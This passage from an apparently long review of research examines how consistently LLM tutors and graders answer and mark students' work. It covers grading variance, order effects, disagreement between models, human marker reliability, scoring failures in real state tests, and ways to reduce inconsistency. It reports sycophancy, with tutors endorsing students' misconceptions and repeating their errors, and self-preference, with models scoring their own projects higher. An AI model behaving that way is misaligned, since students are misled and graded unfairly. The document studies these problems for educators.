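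Leading commercial models were less affected but still changed their marks. The average error rose from 2.4 to 4.4 marks for GPT-5.5 and from 3.5 to 5.2 for Claude Opus 5. On a second exam, in machine learning, the harsh version made seven of the 17 open-weight models more accurate, because their marks had previously been too high. A teacher can't predict the effect of edited instructions from another exam, so the new version needs to be tested on papers that people have already marked.

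### Identical work graded again

Marks can also change when the answer and the instructions stay the same. In *Beyond Unit Tests*, Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro (2026) built a grader for notebooks, documents in which students combine code, graphs and written analysis. They had each of four models grade 23 students' submissions for one machine-learning assignment five times.

| Model | Students with the same total in all five runs | Largest difference for one student |
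|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.2% (15 of 23) | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 47.8% (11 of 23) | 3.0 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.0% (3 of 23) | 6.5 points |
| GPT-5 | 13.0% (3 of 23) | 5.0 points |

GPT-5 is newer and more capable than GPT-4.1 but was much less repeatable. Hajizada and colleagues attribute this largely to temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. GPT-4.1 accepts a temperature of 0, while the GPT-5 models they used require at least 1. A study by Xue and colleagues, which AlGhamdi reviews, isolates this effect better by changing the temperature of a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's agreement with itself over five runs was 0.985 at a temperature of 0 and 0.750 at 1, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Temperature can't explain all the variation, since GPT-4.1-mini also accepts 0 and still gave more than half the students varying totals.

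Schaus and Ronval used Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade 435 handwritten geometry papers from an entrance exam four times each. 49.0% of students got the same total in all four runs. By that measure, the grader was less repeatable than GPT-4.1 in the notebook study and more repeatable than GPT-5. Pass or fail decisions were more consistent, with 94.7% of students either passing every time or failing every time, because a decision changes only if the mark crosses the pass line, which was 20 out of 40.

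Most of the changes were small. Two runs differed by 0.58 marks on average, but for 30 of the 435 students the highest and lowest totals were more than three marks apart.

The rubric helps to explain this pattern. Gemini decided only whether each paper met each of 28 criteria, and a program added up the points. All four runs agreed on 97.1% of these decisions. If the decisions varied independently, all 28 would stay the same for only about 44% of papers (0.971^28), which is close to the 49.0% that had identical totals. Even a very reliable grader will therefore change many totals if the exam has enough separate decisions.

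Agreement between runs also depends on the task. For equations, coordinates and numerical answers, the runs usually agreed on more than 96% of decisions. For two criteria in a written geometry proof, where the grader had to judge whether an argument was sufficient, they agreed on 88.3% and 91.5%. The notebooks contained open-ended work too, which may be one reason their totals varied.

The two studies also used different models, rubrics and numbers of runs, and each extra run gives a total another chance to change, so we can't attribute the gap between their results to any one cause. The comparison of four models on the same notebooks is better evidence that the choice of model matters, although it covers only 23 students.

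Recent models still give different marks to the same work at their default settings. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on projects the models had produced for an adapted undergraduate assignment. When the same model graded the same project three times, its scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average. About half of the change in score between one draft and the next was within this range of chance variation. If the same holds for students' work, a gain of a few points after revision may not mean the work has improved.

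Published repeatability figures can make a grader look more consistent than it is. AlGhamdi had Claude Opus 4.6 grade 15 handwritten exams twice, a week apart, and reports an intraclass correlation of 0.96. An intraclass correlation is roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between exams rather than between grading runs. It can be high just because the students' marks are spread widely. In the geometry exam, the correlation was 0.99 even though half the students got different totals in different runs.

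### Half a mark above the pass line

Suppose a student's expected mark, the average over many grading runs, is 20.5 and the pass line is 20. Suppose also that the marks follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of one mark. The student fails whenever the mark in a run falls more than half a mark below the expected mark:

chance of failing = Φ((pass line − expected mark) / standard deviation) = Φ((20 − 20.5) / 1) = Φ(−0.5) ≈ 31%

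Here Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. A student who deserves to pass would fail in almost one run out of three. Similarly, a student with an expected mark of 19.5 would pass about 31% of the time.

The table shows how the chance of failing depends on the expected mark and on the standard deviation (SD) between runs.

| Expected mark above the pass line | SD of 0.5 marks | SD of 1 mark | SD of 2 marks |
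|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 31% | 40% |
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 31% |
| 2 | under 0.1% | 2% | 16% |

An SD of one mark is realistic. In the geometry exam, the differences between pairs of runs had an SD of 1.14 marks, which implies about 0.8 for a single run (1.14 divided by √2). A student half a mark above the pass mark would then fail about 27% of the time. This is a rough estimate, because the marks didn't follow a bell curve. In two-thirds of the comparisons the mark didn't change, and in a few it changed a lot. Of the 435 students, 23 passed in some runs and failed in others, and their average mark was 19.88.

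Unlike chance variation, a penalty for wording lowers the expected mark. If a grader takes off half a mark on average because a student uses everyday language, the expected mark in the example drops from 20.5 to 20, and the chance of failing rises from 31% to 50%. Averaging several runs wouldn't reduce that chance.

### Marking many students in one conversation

When a teacher pastes one student's work after another into the same chat, this adds another source of variation, because the model has the first 29 students' work in its context when it grades the thirtieth.

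In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Grok 4.1 Fast grade 50 reports by graduate students about software engineering papers. The model graded the reports in three ways: each on its own, all in one conversation in alphabetical order, and all in one conversation in reverse order. They ran each method three times and averaged the results.

When the model graded reports in a single conversation, the grades differed significantly from those it gave when grading each report separately, in either order the researchers used. The ranking of the students also changed. The intraclass correlation, which here measures how well the rankings matched, was 0.37 between separate grading and alphabetical order, and 0.53 between the two orders. When the model graded all 180 reports separately more than once, the correlation between runs was at least 0.67. Chance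 alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the changes, particularly as averaging three runs should have reduced random variation.

Zhou and colleagues also checked how many of the 12 reports with low human grades ended up in the model's bottom 20%. Five did (41.7%) when the model graded reports separately, compared with four (33.3%) and three (25.0%) in the two conversations. With so few reports, this is weak evidence that separate grading is more accurate. Fairness is a stronger reason to start a new conversation for each student, since a student's grade shouldn't depend on whose work the model has already seen.

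AlGhamdi's system also graded students in groups, splitting 60 exams into batches of five or six, each with its own copy of the model. The marks and repeatability figures from such a system don't show whether students would get different marks if the school changed the groups.

Human markers have a similar problem. Schaus and Ronval cite research in which an average paper got a higher mark straight after weak papers and a lower one after strong papers.

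### Disagreement between models

A student's mark can depend even more on which model the school uses. Zhou and colleagues gave all 180 reports to Grok and to GPT-OSS-120B, with the same instructions and a temperature of zero. The two models' grades differed significantly, and their rankings of the students matched poorly. GPT-OSS-120B's rankings also matched poorly from one run to the next. *On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (2026) attributes such disagreement to differences in the models and their training.

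In the calculus paper of the Belgian entrance exam, GLM 5.3 Flash gave an average mark of 25.2 out of 50 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 20.9, although both used the same rubric. The human average was 20.3. With a pass mark of 25, GLM's average was just above it and Gemini's was about four marks below. GLM's marks led to the same pass or fail decision as the human marks in 77% of cases, and Gemini's did in 89%.

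A model that does well on one exam may not do well on another. Habibullah and colleagues compared 17 open-weight models on their two exams and found almost no relation between a model's accuracy on one exam and its accuracy on the other. The least accurate model on the computer vision exam was among the best on the machine learning exam.

Models may also give their own work higher marks. In Alexander's experiment, a model scored its own final project about 9 percentage points higher than the other models did. He tested only projects that models had written, but students who write with the same model that grades them might also have an advantage.

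### How consistent human markers are

Human markers also disagree with each other and with their own earlier marks. The variation between runs of one model is comparable to the variation when one person marks the same work twice, and the variation between models is comparable to the variation when two people mark it.

Sidali, Soret and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models for Automated Short-Answer Question Grading*, measured both kinds of consistency on the same work. Three doctors marked 902 short answers by medical students in Paris as 0, 0.5 or 1, then marked them all again at least three months later. Several models from 2025 also marked the answers twice. Any mark that changed did so by at least half a mark, so the average difference gives an upper limit on the share of answers whose mark changed.

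| Comparison | QWK | Answers with a different mark, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Two human markers | 0.90 to 0.92 | 10% to 14% |
| Human marker 1, marking twice | 0.85 | 14% |
| Human marker 2, marking twice | 0.98 | 2% |
| Human marker 3, marking twice | 0.90 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, marking twice | 0.93 | 8% |
| GPT-5, marking twice | 0.85 | 16% |
| Mistral Pro, marking twice | 0.36 | 56% |

Claude was more consistent with itself than two of the three doctors and less consistent than the third. GPT-5 was about as consistent as the least consistent doctor. Mistral Pro changed its marks far too often to be useful. Claude's agreement with the doctors' majority view was 0.88 to 0.90, and GPT-5's was 0.77 to 0.79. A model can therefore be as consistent as a person and still agree less well with the correct marks.

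The questions caused some of the disagreement. Four of the five questions on which the doctors agreed least were also among the hardest for the best models. A clearer marking guide for such questions might help both people and models.

Human markers can differ more on longer work. Habibullah and colleagues had two people mark each computer vision exam independently, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. The average difference ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 across pairs of markers. If the differences followed a bell curve, one person's mark for a given exam would have a standard deviation of about 2.3. A student half a mark above the pass line would then fail about 41% of the time if one randomly chosen marker graded the exam.

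The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, came within 1.64 marks of the two markers' average. This comparison favours the model, because averaging two people's marks cancels some of their errors. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also tested the model as a third marker. Of the six best combinations of model and instructions, three still did better than a human marker and three did about as well.

Human marks also contain plain mistakes. When Schaus and Ronval looked into large differences between the model's marks and the official ones, they found several cases where the model was right. For some blank answers, an examiner had clicked "100% correct answer" instead of the neighbouring "question not answered". Students who lost marks through such errors usually complained, but nobody reported errors in their favour.

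Human markers are also affected by how an answer looks. Walsh and Ivan cite research in which trained markers gave quite different scores to texts with and without spelling errors, and Schaus and Ronval cite research in which messy handwriting lowered marks for content. An automated grader that ignores spelling could be fairer in this respect than the person it replaces. However, a large exam usually has many human markers with different habits. If a single model grades every paper and undervalues everyday language, every student who writes that way loses marks.

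## What inconsistent answers and marks do to students

Few studies have measured how inconsistent answers and marks affect learning. Some researchers have measured how often rewording changes a model's answer, and others have measured what happens to students who receive a wrong answer or a wrong mark. The claim that students learn less because of unlucky wording is an inference from these two kinds of study. The inference is reasonable, because a wrong explanation should do about the same harm whatever caused it, but it does not show how often that harm occurs.

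### Noticing a chatbot's mistakes

Students rarely notice a chatbot's mistakes, even when they can check them. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make certain factual errors. The 177 participants, college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems with the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. They could report a faulty reply by pressing a button under it, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

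*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) reports that participants had, on average, only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also harmed learning outcomes and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own ability). These figures describe the harm when students encounter errors, so the average harm from a tutor that is rarely wrong would be much smaller.

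Some participants checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't help a beginner. Women and people with less knowledge of the subject had larger drops in practice accuracy when they encountered errors. Non-native English speakers and people who had used chatbots less were less likely to report errors. Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported errors more often, so some loss of trust may be useful.

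*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with errors that nobody had planted. The researchers taught 318 university students Python or game theory, gave a random two-thirds of them access to GPT-4o, and then tested everyone without it. GPT-4o was nearly always right on the Python assignment but often wrong on the harder game theory problems. The researchers classed only 24 of the 158 game theory students with access as correcting its errors, and corrections were much less common on the medium and hard problems than on the easy ones.

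Students with more prior knowledge were more likely to try a problem first, question the AI's answer or correct it, and students who did these things scored higher on the exam. Those who mostly copied did little better than students without AI. But the students chose how to use the AI, so the study can't show that checking its answers caused the higher scores.

Many students know that AI makes mistakes. In *Feedback Without the Wait* (2026), a trial in a large maths class, students accepted that the AI was sometimes wrong and valued it for its immediate feedback. The benefits can outweigh the errors. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports better learning overall, although 10.5% of students' comments on what they disliked or would improve raised the need for greater accuracy. However, a student can know that a tutor is sometimes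 wrong without knowing which reply to doubt. In *An Empirical Study on how Computing Students Interact with Large Language Models* (2026), the difficulties students reported most often were incorrect and generic output, yet monitoring the output was the least common thing they did.

Constant warnings don't solve this, because a chatbot that always expresses uncertainty sounds equally unsure when it is right. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up experiment in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers from such a chatbot, but the effects on learning were mixed.

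### When the student supplies the mistake

Earlier tests showed that tutors also sometimes endorse a student's misconception when the student presses for agreement. To study how this affects students, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot supported the student's mistaken beliefs and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students corrected fewer of their misconceptions, relied more often on unhelpful advice and did worse on the task.

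Participants rated the two chatbots equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The researchers designed the first chatbot to agree, so the experiment shows that agreement can do harm, but it doesn't measure how much harm an ordinary AI tutor does.

A student's error can affect the AI's advice even when the student isn't pressing for agreement. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) asked 60 people to rank items in imaginary survival situations, discuss the ranking with GPT-4o and then submit a final version. People with worse first rankings got worse advice. The more of a person's errors GPT-4o repeated, the less accurate their final ranking tended to be.

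The study tested adults recruited online, with an average age of 50, not students in a classroom, and its results are preliminary. People who started with a poor ranking may also have asked less useful questions. Still, if AI tutors behave the same way, a student who shares mistaken working could get worse help than a classmate who asks the question without it. Training in how to avoid sycophancy made GPT-4o less likely to put wrong items where the user had put them, but no less likely to repeat those items.

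### Wrong marks on practice work

A grader can mislead students by accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) compared the two errors in an introductory programming course. Students described in plain English what a piece of code did, and the grader marked each description right or wrong. The grader was an older kind of program than an LLM and based its marks on words and word pairs. It was about 87% accurate, similar to the course's teaching assistants.

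The researchers analysed 36 online surveys and 29 interviews. To produce enough grading errors, they set the grader to mark two problems right and two wrong, whatever the student wrote. Students later answered slightly altered versions of the problems. The table shows their estimated chance of getting the altered versions right.

| First answer and setting | After a correct mark | After a wrong mark |
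|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, survey | 37% | 16% |
| Wrong answer, interview | 40% | 29% |
| Right answer, survey | 67% | 36% |
| Right answer, interview | 67% | 62% |

The last difference is small enough to be due to chance. Interviewees had to explain their thinking, which may have protected them. The survey, which is closer to ordinary homework, showed clear harm from both kinds of error.

Students were much worse at noticing undeserved credit than at noticing when a right answer had been rejected. In the interviews, they recognised that they were wrong in 32% of the cases where the grader had accepted a wrong answer. When it had rejected a right answer, they still judged the answer to be right in 78% of cases. Many skipped or skimmed the feedback after a good mark, although it included model answers that could have revealed the mistake.

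Students in the survey also had a button for reporting errors, and 17 of the 36 said they hadn't reported every error they noticed. The 15% figure in the chatbot experiment may therefore understate how much students noticed.

When the grader rejected a right answer, students seldom abandoned the correct idea. In 23 cases they then got the altered problem wrong. They still understood the code in 22 of them, but their new wording was often too vague. After a rejection, one student decided that the words "from list x" were unnecessary, although the course required students to name the input. The student then got the later problem wrong by leaving out the input.

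This is some of the closest evidence on how inconsistent marking affects learning. A grader that accepts one wording and rejects another with the same meaning could teach students similar false rules. In these cases, the harm was to how students expressed what they knew, so a teacher who looked only at later marks could mistake it for a loss of understanding.

In the survey, stronger students' chance of getting the altered problem right fell from 45% to 19% after they received undeserved credit, while weaker students' chance fell from 24% to 11%. The stronger students' drop was larger in percentage points, but both groups lost more than half of their original chance. In the chatbot experiment, people with less prior knowledge lost more, so a school can't assume that the same students will always be the most vulnerable.

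### Writing for the machine

Students who expect a grader to be fussy have a reason to spend time on wording instead of content. In the programming study, students guessed on average that the grader rejected 29% to 37% of right answers but accepted only 10% to 11% of wrong ones. They were thus more worried about right answers being rejected, which was also the error they were better at spotting.

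Students may also write differently depending on whether they believe a tutor is human or AI. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (Vu, Shi and Hsu, 2026), 27 programming students had one session with a tutor they believed was human and one with a tutor they believed was AI. The same person wrote the replies in both. Some students said they wrote casually to the "human" and more explicitly to the "AI".

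Making an answer more explicit is worth the effort if it makes a student think through the problem, but a student with a correct answer wastes time trying several versions to find the one the grader accepts. There seem to be no good measurements of how much study time students lose this way. Students can also be unhappy with a grader that helps them. Orgill (2026) describes research in which students with an automated grader wrote proofs that scored 11% better than those of students without it, but only about half said they were satisfied with it and that it had helped.

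### Different answers within one class

Suppose 30 students ask a tutor the same question in their own words, and each has an independent 2% chance of a wrong answer. The chance that at least one student gets a wrong answer is

1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 45%

If each student asks ten such questions during the term, the chance that a tutor with 98% accuracy gives someone a wrong answer rises to 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. The class can expect about six wrong answers.

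The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the tutor gave everyone the same wrong answer to one question in 50, the chance that any student would get a wrong answer to a given question would be only 2%, but each error would mislead all 30 students. The average number of wrong answers per question is 0.6 in both cases. A teacher may notice more easily when a whole class makes the same mistake, since a single confused student looks like someone who didn't study. But if only one student is misled, 29 classmates have the right answer, so students could discover the error by comparing notes. It remains to be tested whether they do compare notes, and which explanation they then believe.

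Errors in a real course fell between these two extremes. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined a statistics mock exam that 70 students took in Munich. An old version of GPT-4, given the teachers' solutions, wrote feedback on each of 38 exercises. Of 2,389 feedback texts, 167 (7%) contained an error. Thirteen exercises had no errors, while two accounted for at least 64. In one of those two, GPT-4 used the wrong table for almost half of the students and so gave them wrong feedback.

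Students who answered incorrectly, and so most needed an explanation, were more likely to get faulty feedback. About 11% of the feedback on wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of the feedback on right ones.

One of the errors depended on how students expressed the answer. Ten students correctly wrote that spending rose by 0.3021 euros for each extra euro of income, but the feedback rejected this and gave the answer as 30 cents, as in the teachers' solution. Students who gave identical answers could also get unequal help. On a multiple-choice question, several students missed the same option. All of them learned from the feedback which one it was, but only some also got an explanation of the concept behind it.

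Herklotz and colleagues counted as an error anything that might confuse or mislead a first-year student, and they didn't measure whether such errors reduced learning. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of students called the feedback useful, so satisfaction is a poor check on accuracy. Some errors are easy to notice, though. In *WIP* (2025), a trial of a circuit-analysis tutor, a student noticed that the tutor had rejected an answer identical to the one it showed as correct.

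### Students who write differently

Direct evidence from outside education shows that a chatbot can serve people less well because of how they write. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) found in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* that Amazon's shopping chatbot, Rufus, gave lower-quality replies to prompts in minoritised dialects of English, and that typos widened the gap.

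*Marked Pedagogies* (2026) found that older models' feedback on writing changed with the description of the student. For students described as learning English, the feedback focused on grammar, spelling and form. For students described as Hispanic, it used words such as "evidence", "claim" and "argument" less often. The description caused these differences, not the student's wording, but they show how one student can get help with an argument while another gets help with capitalization.

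A higher rate of wrong answers does more harm if the same students are also less likely to notice errors, as non-native speakers were in the chatbot experiment. Suppose one group gets wrong answers 2% of the time and catches a fifth of them, while another gets wrong answers 4% of the time and catches a tenth. Undetected errors would then make up 1.6% of the first group's answers and 3.6% of the second's. These numbers are only illustrative, because the two effects still need to be measured in the same students.

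### Scoring failures in Massachusetts and Texas

In 2025, a technical fault in AI scoring gave wrong marks to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in Massachusetts's state tests, though this isn't evidence about rephrasing. Boston.com's *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some marks didn't fit the essays. One mark was off by one point and another by two. A third essay had received 0 out of 7, and a district official who marked it again gave it 6.

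The state had released preliminary results so that districts could report such problems. After Lowell's report, the testing company Cognia investigated and rescored the affected essays, and the state said the problem was resolved in early August. The state said one or two students were affected in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

People also score 10% of the essays to check the AI. If that sample was random, it should have included about 140 of the misscored essays. That is too few, among the 75,000 essays scored by both, to noticeably change the overall agreement between people and the AI. A scoring system can therefore look accurate across a state even if it gives some good essays a zero.

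GovTech reports that the Dallas school district in Texas challenged 4,600 AI-scored tests in 2024 and that human graders raised the scores of about 44% of them. The following year, the share was nearly 40% overall and 85% for third-grade tests.

These aren't error rates for the whole state, because Dallas had to pay $50 for every test whose score didn't rise and so had good reason to send only those it expected to be marked up. Some scores may also have risen because two markers often disagree, though that alone is unlikely to explain a figure of 85%. The unsuccessful challenges of 2024 would have cost about $130,000, which a poorer district might not be able to risk.

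Teachers who review the marks may not catch errors either. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* describes an experiment in which teachers reviewed identical work with a score labelled as coming from an AI or another teacher. The "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger with the AI label when the score was too harsh, but the label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient. Dolan (2026) reports the same study in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

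Students may be more willing to object when an AI marks their work. In EdSurge's *I Built an AI Grading Tool*, a teacher writes that students challenge the AI's marks much sooner than they would challenge the teacher's own. The tool had sometimes missed work because a screenshot cut off the edge of a page, and the teacher restored the points after looking at the original. Those students knew what they had written and could appeal to a teacher who could change the mark.

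## Making answers and marks more consistent

Most ways of making a tutor or grader more consistent change what the model receives or how much it has to decide, rather than the model itself. They require money, teachers' time or an extra message from the student, and some make a system more consistent without making it more accurate.

### Restating the question

Before answering, a tutor can rewrite the student's question in a standard form and ask the student to confirm it. If a student writes "why does it get bigger when u divide fractions", the tutor might ask, "Do you mean dividing a number by a fraction, as in 6 ÷ ½?" If the program then gives the model the restatement instead of the original words, students who confirm the same restatement get answers to the same question.

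Faghih and colleagues tested an automatic version with no confirmation step. They told each model to write several rephrasings of a question, use them to work out what the user meant and then give a single answer. The questions came from SimpleQA, the set of questions about obscure facts. The table shows the percentage of questions each model got right, got wrong or declined to answer, first with the plain question and then with its own rephrasings.

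| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 51.3 → 19.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 10.6 → 8.0 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 53.6 → 62.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 56.7 → 40.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 95.3 → 87.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 97.2 → 77.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 49.0 → 19.7 |

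Six of the seven models gave more right answers, which Faghih and colleagues count as an improvement. But for every 100 questions, GPT-3.5 gave about 3 more right answers and 29 more wrong ones, because it declined far less often, even though the instructions told the models to say so if they didn't know. Only GPT-4.1 gave more right answers with almost no increase in wrong ones. The seventh model, GPT-4o, gave fewer right answers but also fewer wrong ones, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 45% to 49%. For a student who can't check the answer, GPT-4o's change is arguably better than GPT-3.5's.

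The experiment also measured only accuracy, and only on obscure facts. It didn't measure whether the models' answers to different wordings agreed more often afterwards.

Asking the student to confirm a restatement addresses a different problem, misunderstanding. It adds a message, so a tutor should probably do it only when a question has more than one likely meaning. It fails if a beginner agrees to a restatement they don't understand, so the restatement needs an example and should avoid terms the student hasn't used. The restatement must also keep the student's method. If the student has suggested an answer, the tutor can first work out the question without the suggestion, then return to it.

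### Answering from checked course material

A tutor can also search material that a teacher has checked, answer only from what it finds, and decline to answer if it doesn't find enough. Georgia Tech's course assistant, Jill Watson, works this way and also checks that each reply follows from the material. Georgia Tech (2025) says that Jill Watson is more accurate than OpenAI's assistant. In the 2024 study it cites, Jill Watson answered 78.7% of questions correctly and OpenAI's assistant 30.7%. Georgia Tech also gives a "retrieval failure rate" of 43.2% for Jill Watson, which is presumably the share of its wrong answers that came from a failed search.

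A search step can make a tutor more accurate but also more sensitive to wording. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote factual questions to be less formal, less readable, more polite or less grammatical. The share of searches that found the answer fell by about 15% on average and by 40% in the worst case, with informal questions. Grammatical errors did the most harm on average and politeness the least. On one set of questions, rewording lowered the accuracy of models with a search step by 23%, compared with 11% for the same models without one.

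Some of these rewrites also added words, as in "Hey, do you happen to know who wrote Dolores Claiborne? I'm kinda curious!", so length may explain part of the effect. Expanding the question with model-written text and reordering the passages both tended to improve results overall, but the systems remained about as sensitive to wording as before.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) separates the effect of the search from that of the model. Searches for two rephrasings of the same question had only 27% to 52% of their documents in common, depending on the question set. When the researchers gave a small Llama model the same documents for every rephrasing, agreement between its answers rose by 9 to 22 percentage points. On a set of trivia questions, it rose from 77.8% to 88.5%. The search therefore caused much of the inconsistency, but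 the model still gave conflicting answers from identical documents.

A tutor can use the same passages when a student rephrases a question by choosing them by topic instead of by similarity to the student's words. Brisson, Segarra and Smits (2026), in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course*, did this for a French university course on database design. Their program first decides whether the student wants a definition, an explanation, an example, a comparison or the name of something the student has described. The last category would suit a student who asks about Amdahl's law without knowing the term. The program then matches the question to one or more of 43 course concepts and fetches the passages that the teacher has labelled for that purpose, and the language model mainly puts the result into words.

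If the program finds no suitable passage, the tutor explains what it covers and asks the student to rephrase. Brisson and colleagues tested only the labels, not the tutor's replies, using 195 real questions from 24 students. About 73% of the pairs of purpose and concept that the program assigned were correct, but it left many pairs unassigned. The system runs on free models, so the main burden is the teacher's work in dividing and labelling the course material. However, a wrong label leads to the wrong passages every time, and the students asked to rephrase will mostly be those who don't know the standard terms.

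*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) points out that a tutor can link to a valid textbook passage and still misread its conditions. *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) found that when none of the passages contained the answer, giving a model more of them led to more unsupported answers. The researchers suggest that some passages looked relevant enough to stop the model from declining to answer. A test of such a tutor should therefore include questions that the course material doesn't answer.

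Answers can also be correct but incomplete. In *AI Meets Mathematics Education*, an assistant tailored to its course gave complete answers in only 64% of cases.

### Calculating with a program

For a numerical question, the model can write the calculation, have a program carry it out and then explain the result. The program will always return 12 for 6 ÷ ½. The program can also compare a student's answer with the correct one and will recognise equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 0.5.

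The evidence that this would help is indirect. Bhandari and Pardos (2025), in *Can Language Models Grade Algebra Worked Solutions?*, gave three OpenAI models the correct answer to each of 20 algebra questions and asked whether worked solutions matched it. The models agreed with human graders on only 90.6% to 94.4% of 18,000 solutions, although they didn't have to solve anything. A program that simplifies both expressions would probably settle many of these cases, once a model has found the final answer in the student's working. (Other language models had written the solutions, so the rates could differ for students.)

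A developer has to connect the program and decide which forms of an answer count as equal, which takes some work but adds little to the running cost. The method fails when the model sets up the wrong calculation. In the earlier problem about roommates sharing a bill, the program would still divide by four people instead of five. A calculator therefore prevents arithmetic slips but not misreadings, which are more affected by wording. It also can't check whether an explanation is sound.

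### Training on rephrased questions

A developer can also train the model to treat rephrasings alike. For RoParQ, Choi trained three small open-weight models on multiple-choice questions in their original wording and a rephrased version. Choi instructed each model to restate the question, write its own rephrasing and check that it would choose the same option for both.

Choi's measure of consistency, XParaCon, uses a model's accuracy on each of three wordings of a question:

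XParaCon = −log₂(average over all questions of the standard deviation of the three accuracies)

A higher score means more consistent results, and an increase of 1 means the average standard deviation has halved. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model and subject | Accuracy | XParaCon |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% → 79.8% | 2.186 → 2.629 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 73.8% → 68.5% | 1.924 → 2.316 |
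| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 2.663 → 2.854 |
| Mistral 7B, maths | 34.4% → 40.5% | 2.728 → 2.617 |
| Qwen 3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 2.848 → 2.920 |
| Qwen 3 4B, maths | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.489 → 4.856 |

Llama became more consistent in general knowledge, where its average standard deviation fell from about 22 to 16 percentage points. It also became more consistent in maths, but got about five more questions in every 100 wrong. Choi calls this a minor decline, but for a maths tutor the extra errors would outweigh the gain in consistency.

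Llama's gains may also be overstated, because Choi chose questions that this same Llama model had answered inconsistently. Almost any change to the model would probably have made those answers more consistent. The other two models, which were not used to choose the questions, gained much less on general knowledge questions.

The measure can also be misleading by itself. Before training, Mistral had a higher XParaCon score in maths than Llama, although it got only 34% of the questions right and Llama got 74%.

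*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* describes another kind of training that rewards an answer for resembling the model's answers to other rephrasings of the same question. On trivia questions, the researchers also rewarded correct answers. Agreement rose from 77.8% to 91.3%, and the share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 56% to 77%. On two sets of open-ended questions, they rewarded only similarity. Agreement rose by 10 and 6 points, while accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on one set and fell from 61% to 59% on the other. To discourage the model from earning the reward with poor answers, they also penalised it for moving too far from its original behaviour.

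Training requires rephrasings that have been checked, computing power and access to the model, and the developer has to repeat it when the model changes. Most schools cannot do this themselves, but they can ask a vendor for accuracy and consistency figures from before and after the training.

### Splitting the rubric into yes-or-no criteria

A grader that gives a single overall mark has to combine several judgements at once. Malaquias (2026), in *Prosa*, argues that this makes the mark harder to reproduce. For the spoon question, a teacher could instead write two criteria: "Does the answer say or imply that both spoons are at the same temperature?" and "Does it say, in any words, that metal takes heat from the hand faster?" The model answers yes or no to each, and a program adds up the marks.

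*ResearchRubrics* (2025) tested how closely models agreed with people when judging AI-written research reports. Agreement rose from about 0.55 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect, when the criteria had two levels instead of three. Some of that gain arises because two judges are more likely to agree by chance when they have fewer options. The criteria should also fit the question. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a study in which criteria written for each question worked far better than general ones.

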